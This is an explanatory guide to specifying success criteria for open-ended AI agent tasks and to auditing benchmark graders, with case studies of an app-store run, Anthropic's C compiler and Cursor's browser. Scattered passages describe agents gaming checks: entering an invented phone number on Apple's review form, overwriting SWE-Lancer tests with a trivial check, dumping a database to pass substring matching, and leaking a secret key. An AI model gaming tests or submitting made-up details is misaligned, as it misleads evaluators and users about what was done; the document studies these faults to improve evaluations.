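# How to specify and judge whether an AI agent has completed an open-ended real-world task

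## What must be specified before a task counts as done

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People now give agents open-ended jobs, such as shipping an app, finishing a freelance project or answering a research question. Whether an agent has finished such a job is often disputable, because there is no answer key and because people, websites and outside companies all affect the result. Evaluators still have to judge whether the agents they test succeeded. Forecasters write questions about what agents will accomplish by some future date, and someone must later decide the answers. Both groups need a specification, which is a statement, written before the run, of what will count as success and under what conditions.

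### One run, several verdicts

Publishing a simple app in Apple's App Store seems to have an obvious end point. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent this task. The agent had to write the app, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's forms, submit the app and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers. The app went live after people intervened five times.

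Whether the agent published an app depends on what is being claimed. An app that the agent wrote and submitted did reach the store. But the agent did not work alone, because Apple's policy requires a person to set up the developer account and start the public release. The run also doesn't establish whether an agent can see an app through review the way a developer does, since Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections for it to answer. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues could therefore write accurately near the top that an agent "built and published an iOS app to the App Store" and further down that it "couldn't completely automate the task".

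Even "published" can mean several things. Apple's developer help page *App and submission statuses* lists more than a dozen statuses for an app. An app that has passed review may stay at "Pending Developer Release" until somebody releases it manually. "Ready for Distribution" means that Apple has approved the app, though the developer's agreements with Apple must also be in effect. A separate status, "Available", means that users in a given country can get the app. An app can be available in one country but not another because the developer hasn't provided a tax form for Brazil or, for a game, a registration number for mainland China. An evaluator who counts the task as done at approval and one who waits until users in Brazil can download the app could therefore record opposite results on the same day.

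### The eight parts of a specification

A specification that settles in advance what counts as done has eight parts. The table lists each part with its equivalent in a driving test, where most people already accept that the details matter.

| Part | What to write down | In a driving test |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Name the model and the software around it. | This learner drives this car, which has an automatic gearbox. |
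| Task | Say what the agent has to bring about. | The learner drives a route and parks at the end. |
| Environment | List the accounts, tools and outside services the agent will work with. | The test takes place on public roads, in traffic. |
| Budget | Cap the money, computation, time and attempts. | The learner has forty minutes and one attempt. |
| Help allowed | Say what people may do during the run. | The examiner may give directions but may not steer. |
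| Success test | State the observation that separates a pass from a fail. | A pass means no dangerous fault and only a few small ones. |
| Judge | Name whoever or whatever applies the success test. | The examiner decides, and the learner's own instructor does not. |
| Date | Fix when the run happens and which version of the rules applies. | The rules in force that morning apply. |

Existing templates cover some of this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a standard format in which a task consists of a computational environment, instructions for the agent and, optionally, code that scores the result. This format specifies the task and the environment, and sometimes the success test and the judge. Whoever sets up the run has to specify the rest.

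The system tested needs to be identified by both its model and its scaffold, because a model on its own cannot click a button or remember yesterday's work. The scaffold, which many people call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and control loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* grew out of a question from one of its writers, who had heard many conflicting explanations of the two words at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms but uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs the tests and collects the grades. It also states that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. In the app-store run, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the scaffold was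 OpenClaw, a program for running AI assistants. The researchers left OpenClaw mostly at its defaults but had it wake the agent every 5 minutes instead of every 30, which raised the bill considerably.

A score can change greatly while the model stays the same. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule used to compare systems. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Because the fixes and the new scaffold were introduced together, the two scores don't show how much each contributed, but they do show that the original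 42% depended heavily on how the model was tested.

The environment in the app-store run consisted of a Mac virtual machine on which the agent had wide permissions, accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple, and the App Store itself. People spent about eight hours setting this up. Whoever writes the specification must decide whether those hours are part of the environment, and so don't count against the agent, or are help. Under the second, stricter rule, no agent has yet done this task without a good deal of help. Kapoor and colleagues treated the hours as setup and reported them separately, so readers can apply the stricter rule if they prefer it.

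Budget and help also change what a result means. The engineer Nicholas Carlini had Claude agents build a C compiler (a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run) for about $20,000. The claim that agents can write a C compiler would mean something different if the work had cost $20. In the app-store run, the researchers told the agent beforehand that it could freely hand over some chores, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to block bots, and that they would count only avoidable requests against it. They worried that without this rule the agent would avoid asking for help even when it should.

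For the success test, Anthropic's guide distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic also recommends wording the test so that two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on the same run. "An app that users in the United States can download" would probably meet this standard, while "a good app" would not.

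A judge, or grader, can be a program, a language model, a human expert or an outside institution. In the app-store run, Apple decided whether the app could go into the store, and the researchers decided which interventions counted against the agent. Apple applied its own standard and approved an app whose sound switch did nothing. Finding out whether the app works well therefore requires another judge.

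The date matters because the rules and labels that a specification relies on can change. MacTrast's *Apple Starts Allowing EU Developers Add Alternative App Marketplaces* (2024) reports that Apple renamed the status "Ready for Sale" to "Ready for Distribution" and that the new label indicates only that an app can be published. A success test from 2023 that relied on "Ready for Sale" would have referred to a label that no longer existed. The internet also changes, so an agent that attempts the task a year later can find more worked examples online, perhaps including accounts of the first run. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that repeating the same evaluation after a year no longer gives a comparable result.

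### Evaluators control the run and forecasters do not

An evaluator can repair a specification during the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues held two dry runs, which stopped short of submitting an app for Apple's review, and fixed faults in the scaffold before the real attempt. They could also watch the agent, restart crashed software, read the logs afterwards and explain their judgment calls in print. If the success test proved too crude, they could say so and report the details alongside the result.

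A forecasting question concerns a future event, such as "Will an AI agent publish an app in Apple's App Store without human help before 1 January 2028?", and people answer it with probabilities. Its resolution criteria specify which events make it resolve yes, no or to a given value. The resolver is the person, panel, vote or program with authority to declare the outcome. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, only administrators can resolve questions, although the platform may assign a Resolution Council, an individual or group that decides the outcome, to the few questions it considers most important. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept them as the basis for their scores. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them is likely to get a poor score through no fault of their own.

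The example question would have this problem. If "without human help" excludes any run in which a person starts the public release, the question can never resolve yes as long as Apple's policy requires that step. Exempting the steps Apple requires would still leave it unclear whether a reminder about a password counts as help. A forecaster has to settle such points for models and scaffolds that do not exist yet, in runs that strangers will design for their own purposes. Metaculus acknowledges that most questions cannot give a clear direction for every possible future, which they would have to do to rule out annulment (closing a question without an outcome, so that nobody's forecast counts).

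The evidence needed to judge a task may also be missing. An evaluator can record how often people intervened, but a forecaster depends on someone else having recorded and published it. That is unlikely at present. When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed tests on long real-world tasks, almost every one lacked a clearly defined target, a record of interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability. A resolver may be able to see that an agent's app is in the store but not be able to find out who put it there. Criteria that depend on unpublished facts therefore need a rule for how to resolve the question if those facts are never published.

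### From single questions to open-world evaluations

How much a specification must spell out depends on the kind of test. Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluation methods in five levels. The first is sets of short-answer questions, often multiple choice, such as MMLU and GPQA. These are easy to grade, but few people use models to answer multiple-choice questions. The second level, open-ended chat tests such as WildBench, captures more of how people use models, but only in short exchanges. The third is agent benchmarks that record only the outcome. SWE-bench, for instance, gives an agent a reported software fault and runs tests on the repair. The fourth level adds close reading of the agent's logs, which can reveal that it passed by exploiting a flaw in the test. This level includes METR's time-horizon work, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time they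 take skilled humans. The fifth is the open-world evaluation, which tests an agent on one or a few long, messy real-world tasks that evaluators judge mainly by closely studying what the agent did.

The format of a multiple-choice test settles most of the eight parts, since nobody helps, there is hardly any environment, and answers are marked against a key. In an open-world evaluation, someone has to choose every part. Official guidance has so far concentrated on the more automated tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, presents a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks and acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network on AI measurement, excludes evaluations of agents because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design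 and how to set up the sandbox, the closed environment in which most tests run.

To place a given test on the range, Kapoor and colleagues ask about five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms, or does it work in a sandbox?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another, or only minutes or hours?
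- Number of tasks: are there few enough for people to examine each attempt closely?
- Human intervention: may people help during the run when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
- Method of evaluation: does the verdict rest mainly on detailed study of the logs, or on one average score over many runs?

No single answer decides whether an evaluation is open-world. The app-store run clearly qualifies on openness, number of tasks and intervention. Duration is less clear-cut, because the agent needed only about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple's review took up nearly all of the following ten days. Kapoor and colleagues count Carlini's compiler project as open-world even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people followed closely and judged on its qualities. A change in grading can also make a test more or less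 open-world while its tasks stay the same. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for human experts to grade, but people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model, which works much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

Some work with agents falls outside the range. Anthropic, for example, used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser mainly to get them fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count such a project as an evaluation only if somebody documents the agent's part in it systematically and publicly. This matters for forecasting questions too, because many of the most striking future claims about agents will probably come from companies that were trying to get something done, without an evaluator involved.

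### The letter and the spirit of a criterion

The letter of a criterion is what its words require, and its spirit is what its writer wanted to find out. An agent can satisfy either one without the other. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, in a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but failed the test as written. In the app-store run, the agent put an invented phone number on Apple's review form, and the app still met the letter of "published".

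Evaluators can narrow the gap between a task's wording and its intent by telling the agent more. NIST, which searched the records of its own past tests for cheating, advises evaluators to put clear rules in the task prompt and standardise what agents may use. Evaluators can also report that a run satisfied the wording but not the intent, and leave readers to weigh the two. The resolver of a forecasting question usually has to choose between them. Metaculus follows a reasonable interpretation of the written text whenever it can, because that is the text forecasters saw when they made their predictions. A forecaster who cares whether the phone number is real has to write that into the criteria before the question opens.

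## Choosing the claim and the tasks that will test it

Writing a specification starts with the claim that a success would support. "An agent can publish an app" could be a claim about programming skill, about getting through Apple's paperwork, or about how easily a spammer could fill the store with junk. Each claim concerns a different construct, the ability an evaluator wants to measure, as distinct from the test score. Kapoor and colleagues were interested in the paperwork, so they asked only for a simple app, and the agent wrote one for breathing exercises. Such a simple app would have been little evidence of programming skill. They recommend that evaluators state which capability they are measuring and which claims would follow from a successful run.

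The claim also has to specify whether it is about what an agent can do at best or what it usually does. One success in fifty attempts may be enough to warn Apple about spam, since a spammer can keep trying, but it would not be enough for a developer who wants to hand over next week's release. A single well-funded run can show that an agent is able to do a task, while estimating its usual performance takes many runs.

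Once the claim is written down, an evaluator can ask whether an agent could pass each candidate task without the ability in question, and whether an agent with that ability could still fail it. If neither is possible, the task has task validity. Few tasks fully meet this standard, so benchmark scores can be too high or too low.

### Why benchmark scores can be too high

Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. This requires an environment, an instruction and an automatic score, the same three parts that make up a benchmark. Harbor, for example, is a platform for both running evaluations and training. Test tasks often leak into training data, and even if they stay secret,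 a developer can train on tasks that closely resemble them.

This shows how scores could rise without the ability rising, but not how often that happens. Training on one kind of task can also teach the real skill, and finding out whether it has requires a check that the developers did not train for. Kapoor and colleagues cite METR's finding that software maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench repairs that pass the automated tests, and evidence that agents' average accuracy has improved much faster than their reliability. Both findings suggest that scores overstate usefulness, but they don't show that training is the cause. Tests that never check whether code is readable will pass unreadable code from any agent, however its developers trained it.

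Making a task precise can also change what it measures. For *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had asked on forums and social media. Most had no fixed answer, so annotators rewrote them until each had one short answer that a program could find by matching text. The team compared each rewritten task with the original and rebuilt it if more than half of the required abilities and surroundings no longer matched. The rewritten questions were still hard, with the best agent answering about 35% correctly and people about 69%. But someone who asks an open question often needs help working out what a good answer would look like, and the rewritten tasks don't test whether an agent can give that help. A high score would therefore be better evidence that an agent can find facts with tools than that it can help the people who asked.

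### Why benchmark scores can be too low

An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It may be blocked by a CAPTCHA, hit a rate limit (a cap on how often a program may use a service) or get stuck on a button that doesn't respond properly. In the app-store run, four of the five interventions dealt with Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. Without human help during the run, a benchmark's designers would have had to work around these obstacles or count them against the agent. Benchmarks also have small budgets per task, because repeating a $1,000 run hundreds of times is too expensive.

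Whether a CAPTCHA distorts the result depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an agent can understand and complete a web form, the CAPTCHA is incidental and a person should solve it. But if the claim is that a business can leave the agent alone on the live web, an agent that a CAPTCHA stops has failed. The argument that benchmarks understate agents' ability is therefore much stronger for claims about what agents could do under good conditions than for claims about unattended use today.

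Evaluators can test the argument about budgets by raising the limits, as happened with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from real freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the benchmark's first runs gave agents one hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average, and that little of the relevant software was installed. The developers then extended the time limit considerably and installed more tools. Claude Opus 4.5, tested after these changes, still scored only 4%, so the short limit probably wasn't the main obstacle. However, some agents still had to use less capable substitutes for Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux desktop that one of the scaffolds used.

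On CORE-Bench, by contrast, a new scaffold and repairs to the test more than doubled Opus 4.5's score. An evaluator who suspects a score is too low has to check the particular benchmark, because the general argument doesn't establish how much of a low score comes from the test conditions.

### What three benchmarks of paid work leave out

Brand and Burnham reviewed three benchmarks that aim to measure economically valuable work outside programming.

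| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Kind of work | Mostly multimedia, such as video editing and product art | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Where the tasks come from | Projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for models |
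| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |

In one Remote Labor Index project, the agent has to work from photographs to produce a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of its features. One GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a prospective client of a medical equipment manufacturer. In an APEX-Agents task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU privacy law. The task folder contains the relevant documents, along with privacy laws from outside the EU and files about an unrelated client.

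The clutter in APEX-Agents is deliberate, because office workers have to find the relevant file before they can use it. About nine in ten of its tasks end in a written answer, which a language model checks against a list of facts. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffold lowered the models' scores. It offers 79 tools, which the agent has to manage itself, and many of them wrap common Python programs that the models could probably have used directly. Brand and Burnham also can't tell how unrepresentative of ordinary work the tasks became when they were made harder for models. If the tasks are unrepresentative in this way, a score of 30% would understate how much ordinary work in these professions the agents could do.

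All three benchmarks leave out interaction. The agent receives one prompt, works alone and hands in one set of files. It can't ask the client what "modern" means or show a draft and revise it. The tasks also leave out the policies, strategy and history of a real business. The task writers removed confidential and personal details, which may have made the data simpler. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. For example, one asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

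For these reasons, Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs. They expect workers would instead hand over the execution of tasks to AI and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. Their conclusion about high scores is hard to dispute, because a test that never requires an agent to find out what a client wants can't show that it is able to. Their prediction about jobs is less certain, since it rests on the comparison with programming.

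The choice of tasks also affects the reported result. In February 2026 the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, where the figure includes ties with human work. Any of the three could have supported a claim about the share of "economically valuable work" that agents can do, so the claim has to name the kind of work.

### Choosing the summary number

Evaluators usually summarize results on many tasks as a single number, and the choice of number is part of the claim. The simplest is the share of tasks passed, which counts a ten-minute job and a two-week job equally. Another is the share of value earned, which weights each task by its price. An agent that completes nine freelance projects worth $100 each and fails a tenth worth $2,000 has passed 90% of the tasks but earned 31% of the available money.

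Price is an imperfect guide to difficulty. The most expensive of the ten public projects in the Remote Labor Index was a set of interior designs that took 22 hours, while the earbuds project took 60. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the $600 clients paid for an average project in the index. Share of value therefore suits claims about money better than claims about ability. For example, it suits a claim about how much of a freelance budget a client could redirect to agents.

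METR summarises results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It estimates one as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR uses the times of those who succeed to assign each task a length. Where it has no such times, it estimates the length.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and METR records which attempts pass.
3. METR fits a curve that falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.
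4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or whatever success rate it wants to report.

The fitted curve is a logistic curve, and it can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and p is one half for any k.

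On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. At 80% success, (t/h)^k has to equal 0.25, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. With t at 27 minutes and h at 289 minutes, k comes to about 0.58. The formula then gives the chance of success at other lengths:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Estimated chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
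|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The same curve therefore supports both "Opus 4.5 can do tasks of almost five hours" and "Opus 4.5 can do tasks of about half an hour", although the first figure is nearly eleven times the second. The 50% figure suits work in which failures are easy to spot and the agent can try again. For work that nobody will check, even an 80% success rate may be too low. Neither figure is the time the agent itself takes, and they may not apply to work unlike METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

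METR has since revised these estimates. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on a new set of tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate also depends on how METR treats runs in which the agent cheated. A claim that cites a time horizon therefore needs to give the success rate and the version of the test.

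### Anthropic's C compiler

Two demonstrations from early 2026 led to disputes in which both sides mostly agreed on the facts. In February, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 Claude agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for about $20,000. He reported that it could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three processor families. He also reported that it could compile large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access.

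Carlini listed the compiler's faults. It relied on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, the programs that turn compiled code into a finished file, still had bugs, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. With all its optimisations on, the code it produced was still less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. He had originally asked for an optimising compiler with no dependencies, so the task was only partly done by that standard.

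Outside testers found more problems. An early bug report was titled "Hello world does not compile", after the first program most beginners write. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent tester compiled every C source file in the kernel but could not link them into a working kernel. This is compatible with Carlini's report if GCC's linker counts as part of the environment, but much harder to reconcile with it if the compiler must do the whole job. The tester also compiled the database SQLite correctly, but it ran at least 737 times slower than GCC's version.

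Lattner (2026), who built Clang, a rival to GCC, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He considered it a milestone for AI and compared it to the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. But he thought several design choices were better suited to passing the tests than to compiling C in general, and he doubted the compiler would work well on programs outside its test suite. His worry is a version of the argument that precise targets inflate scores, except that here the agents optimised for the tests during the task itself.

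Regehr's research group makes tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler errors, which Regehr (2026) used to check this. Somebody had already tried two of these tools on the compiler, which silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr collected failures and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair each one. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool exposed no further errors. The compiler was thus less correct than the test suites had indicated, as Lattner suspected, but the faults were shallower than his account suggests, at least for the part of C that the tools cover. Regehr still concluded that people who work on production compilers would not consider it even a useful prototype.

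Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute to an unclear construct. Carlini explained that he wanted to find the limit of what models could barely achieve, but he didn't say how good the compiler had to be to count as a success. Admirers compared the result with what agents had managed before, and critics compared it with GCC. This run gives good support to the claim that agents can keep a large, well-specified project going for two weeks, but none to the claim that they can write a compiler fit to replace GCC. Carlini wrote that his compiler was not yet a replacement for a real one. A criterion such as "builds Linux with its own assembler and linker, and produces code at least as fast as GCC's unoptimised output" would have made the standard clear, and by Carlini's account the compiler would have failed it.

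### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, announced in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had spent nearly a week building a web browser "from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. The announcement included a video of the browser and a link to the code, but no instructions for running it. The Decoder covered the project in *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, and called the result "a working browser" later in the same headline.

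Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile and that none of the latest 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either. The programmer acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked, and proposed as a minimum standard that it should compile and display a trivial web page.

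The browser met the second half of that standard soon afterwards. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, demonstrated it to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. It loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably, with JavaScript turned off. Lin explained that he had let agents save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have slowed the other agents down. At their peak the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 versions could represent only a few minutes of work. This weakens the inference that the browser had never compiled, but it doesn't address the complaint that Cursor had published a claim without identifying a version that readers could check.

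The code was poor by ordinary standards. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that the browser worked at all but did not consider it a good browser engine. The claim that it was built "from scratch" was also doubtful. The agents had copied in an existing library to handle some page layouts and borrowed a JavaScript engine. Lin said he had never told them how much they had to write themselves.

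Lin answered criticism of the browser by saying it had never been the point. He was studying the harness that coordinated the agents, and the browser was only an example for it to work on. If the harness is being tested, a slow browser with untidy code could still be a success. But a claim about the harness needs a comparison with something simpler, and the announcement's headline result didn't include one. The critic, embedding-shapes, provided a rough comparison. Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a 20,000-line browser that displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries. This shows that a browser able to display some pages is weak evidence that a task needs hundreds of agents. It doesn't show that Lin's harness was useless, because the two browsers may differ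 a great deal in what they can do, and a person steered the smaller project throughout.

Cloudflare's later project, an AI-assisted browser, fixed its target in advance. *Introducing Kitesurf* reports that the company's engineers made progress once they gave the AI a clear definition of success. They used the Web Platform Tests, a large public collection of checks on browser behaviour. A pass rate on those tests would have given Cursor and its critics the same figure to discuss. It would also have given the agents a target to optimise for, as Carlini's test suites did.

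## Checking success with a program

The Web Platform Tests that Cloudflare used are an automatic grader, a program that decides whether an attempt passed. It applies the same rule to every run and is easy to repeat, but it checks only what its author wrote down. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which describes a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, gives the example of an agent asked for the shortest walking route. If the grader looked only at the stops along the way, a driving route would also pass.

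*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that the task matches the ability it is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader records a pass if, and only if, the agent did the task. A score is evidence of ability only if both hold, and each can fail in two directions.

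| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The agent finds a shortcut, such as reading the stored answer. | The task is impossible, for instance because a website limits the agent's requests. |
| Outcome validity | A wrong repair passes because the tests miss the case that it breaks. | The grader rejects a correct answer because of its format. |

Zhu and colleagues turned these two requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers reporting. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, published accounts of faults, and their own experience of building benchmarks. Under the items on task validity, developers should, for example, state which software versions the agent should use, clear away anything left over from the previous task, and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. The items on outcome validity depend on the kind of grader.

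### Matching an answer

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. This works for questions with one short answer, such as a date or a total, though a match doesn't show how the agent found the answer. Exact matching marks correct answers wrong when they're in an unexpected form, as when CORE-Bench's grader rejected "96.12". Developers can prevent many of these errors by stating the required format in the task and accepting equivalent forms.

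Substring matching is a looser method that passes any reply containing the stored answer. It allows extra words, but it also passes "not refundable" when the stored answer is "refundable", and an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found this last fault in tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the grader checks for text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes.

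An agent can also pass a check by guessing. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 75 medical tasks, makes this less likely by bundling several questions into one task and requiring every answer to be right. An agent that guesses at random will get one yes-or-no question right half the time, but ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Bundling also increases the effect of errors in the stored answers. If 1% of them are wrong, an agent that answers everything correctly will still fail nearly 10% of ten-question tasks.

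### Running tests on code

For code, the grader can run the program and see what it does. SWE-bench takes its tasks from faults that the developers of open-source Python projects have already fixed, and checks each repair with two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. One set fails on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair. The other passes before the repair and should still pass afterwards, to confirm that the agent hasn't broken anything else that the tests cover.

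Tests check behaviour only on the inputs someone chose. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which experts had screened, without correctly fixing the code. They report that this error put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places in the wrong order.

Fuzz testing covers more cases by generating random inputs and comparing the program's output with that of a trusted one. The inputs have to vary enough to expose incorrect programs. For example, the common function ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a test that used only negative numbers would pass a program that always returned zero. The tester for KernelBench, a benchmark that asks agents to write programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers in each array but never the array's shape or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of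 these programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

End-to-end tests carry out the steps a user would take, such as logging in, placing an order and receiving a confirmation. They can catch faults that appear only when the parts work together, but a slow page or a timing difference can change the result from one run to the next.

An agent may also be able to access the tests. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files without knowing the password. By replacing each test with a check that 1 equals 1, it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. This does not show that any published score was obtained this way. Liu and colleagues avoid the risk by adding the answers and the grading code only after the agent has finished.

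### Inspecting the final state

A grader can also check what the agent changed, such as a booking in a database or a cell in a spreadsheet. This suits tasks that can be done in many ways, because only the end result counts. It also doesn't rely on the agent's own report.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built *OpenComputer*, a set of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, on this principle. For each application, they generated a program that reads its saved files, databases or internal settings directly. A screenshot can look right while the saved file is wrong. They report that their programs agreed with human judges more closely than a language model did, especially where success depended on details that screenshots don't show. They were testing their own system, but these missing details are a plausible explanation for the language model's lower agreement.

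State checks have failed in several ways. The best-known case is tau-bench, where 38% of the airline tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should recognise this and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the shop tasks, doing nothing scores only 6%.

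CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites through known security holes, had graders that could count a trace of an attack as a successful attack. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the command SLEEP, but an agent could put that word in a query without the database executing it. Zhu and colleagues found that this fault had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Another grader checked whether the website had contacted a forbidden server, but the agent could contact that server itself. Blocking this route lowered success rates by another 10%. Zhu and colleagues give the overall reduction in overestimation as 33 points, which seems to be 32.5 rounded.

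Websites also change after a benchmark's release. In the original OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working because live sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The leading open-source agent's Chrome score came out 28 points too low. OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The copies are stable, but they don't block bots or change their layout as the real sites do, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents would cope with such obstacles.

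Finally, a state check misses damage to anything it doesn't cover. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a code project as requested but leaked a secret key contained in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the disk was almost full but still filled it with audio files for the task. The checklist therefore recommends that graders also examine things that should have stayed the same. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks have separate checks for such side effects.

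### Scoring by a language model

Some results have no fixed form. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but not whether the email suits its recipient. Developers often have a language model judge such work against written criteria. The model can handle unexpected wording, but its verdict may depend on how the criteria are phrased, and it may accept work that only looks right.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used a language model to grade some questions whose correct answer was "N/A", and the model accepted an empty reply as correct. This error, together with substring matching that ignored irrelevant extra text, inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to measure a model judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it, and to check whether an agent can manipulate it.

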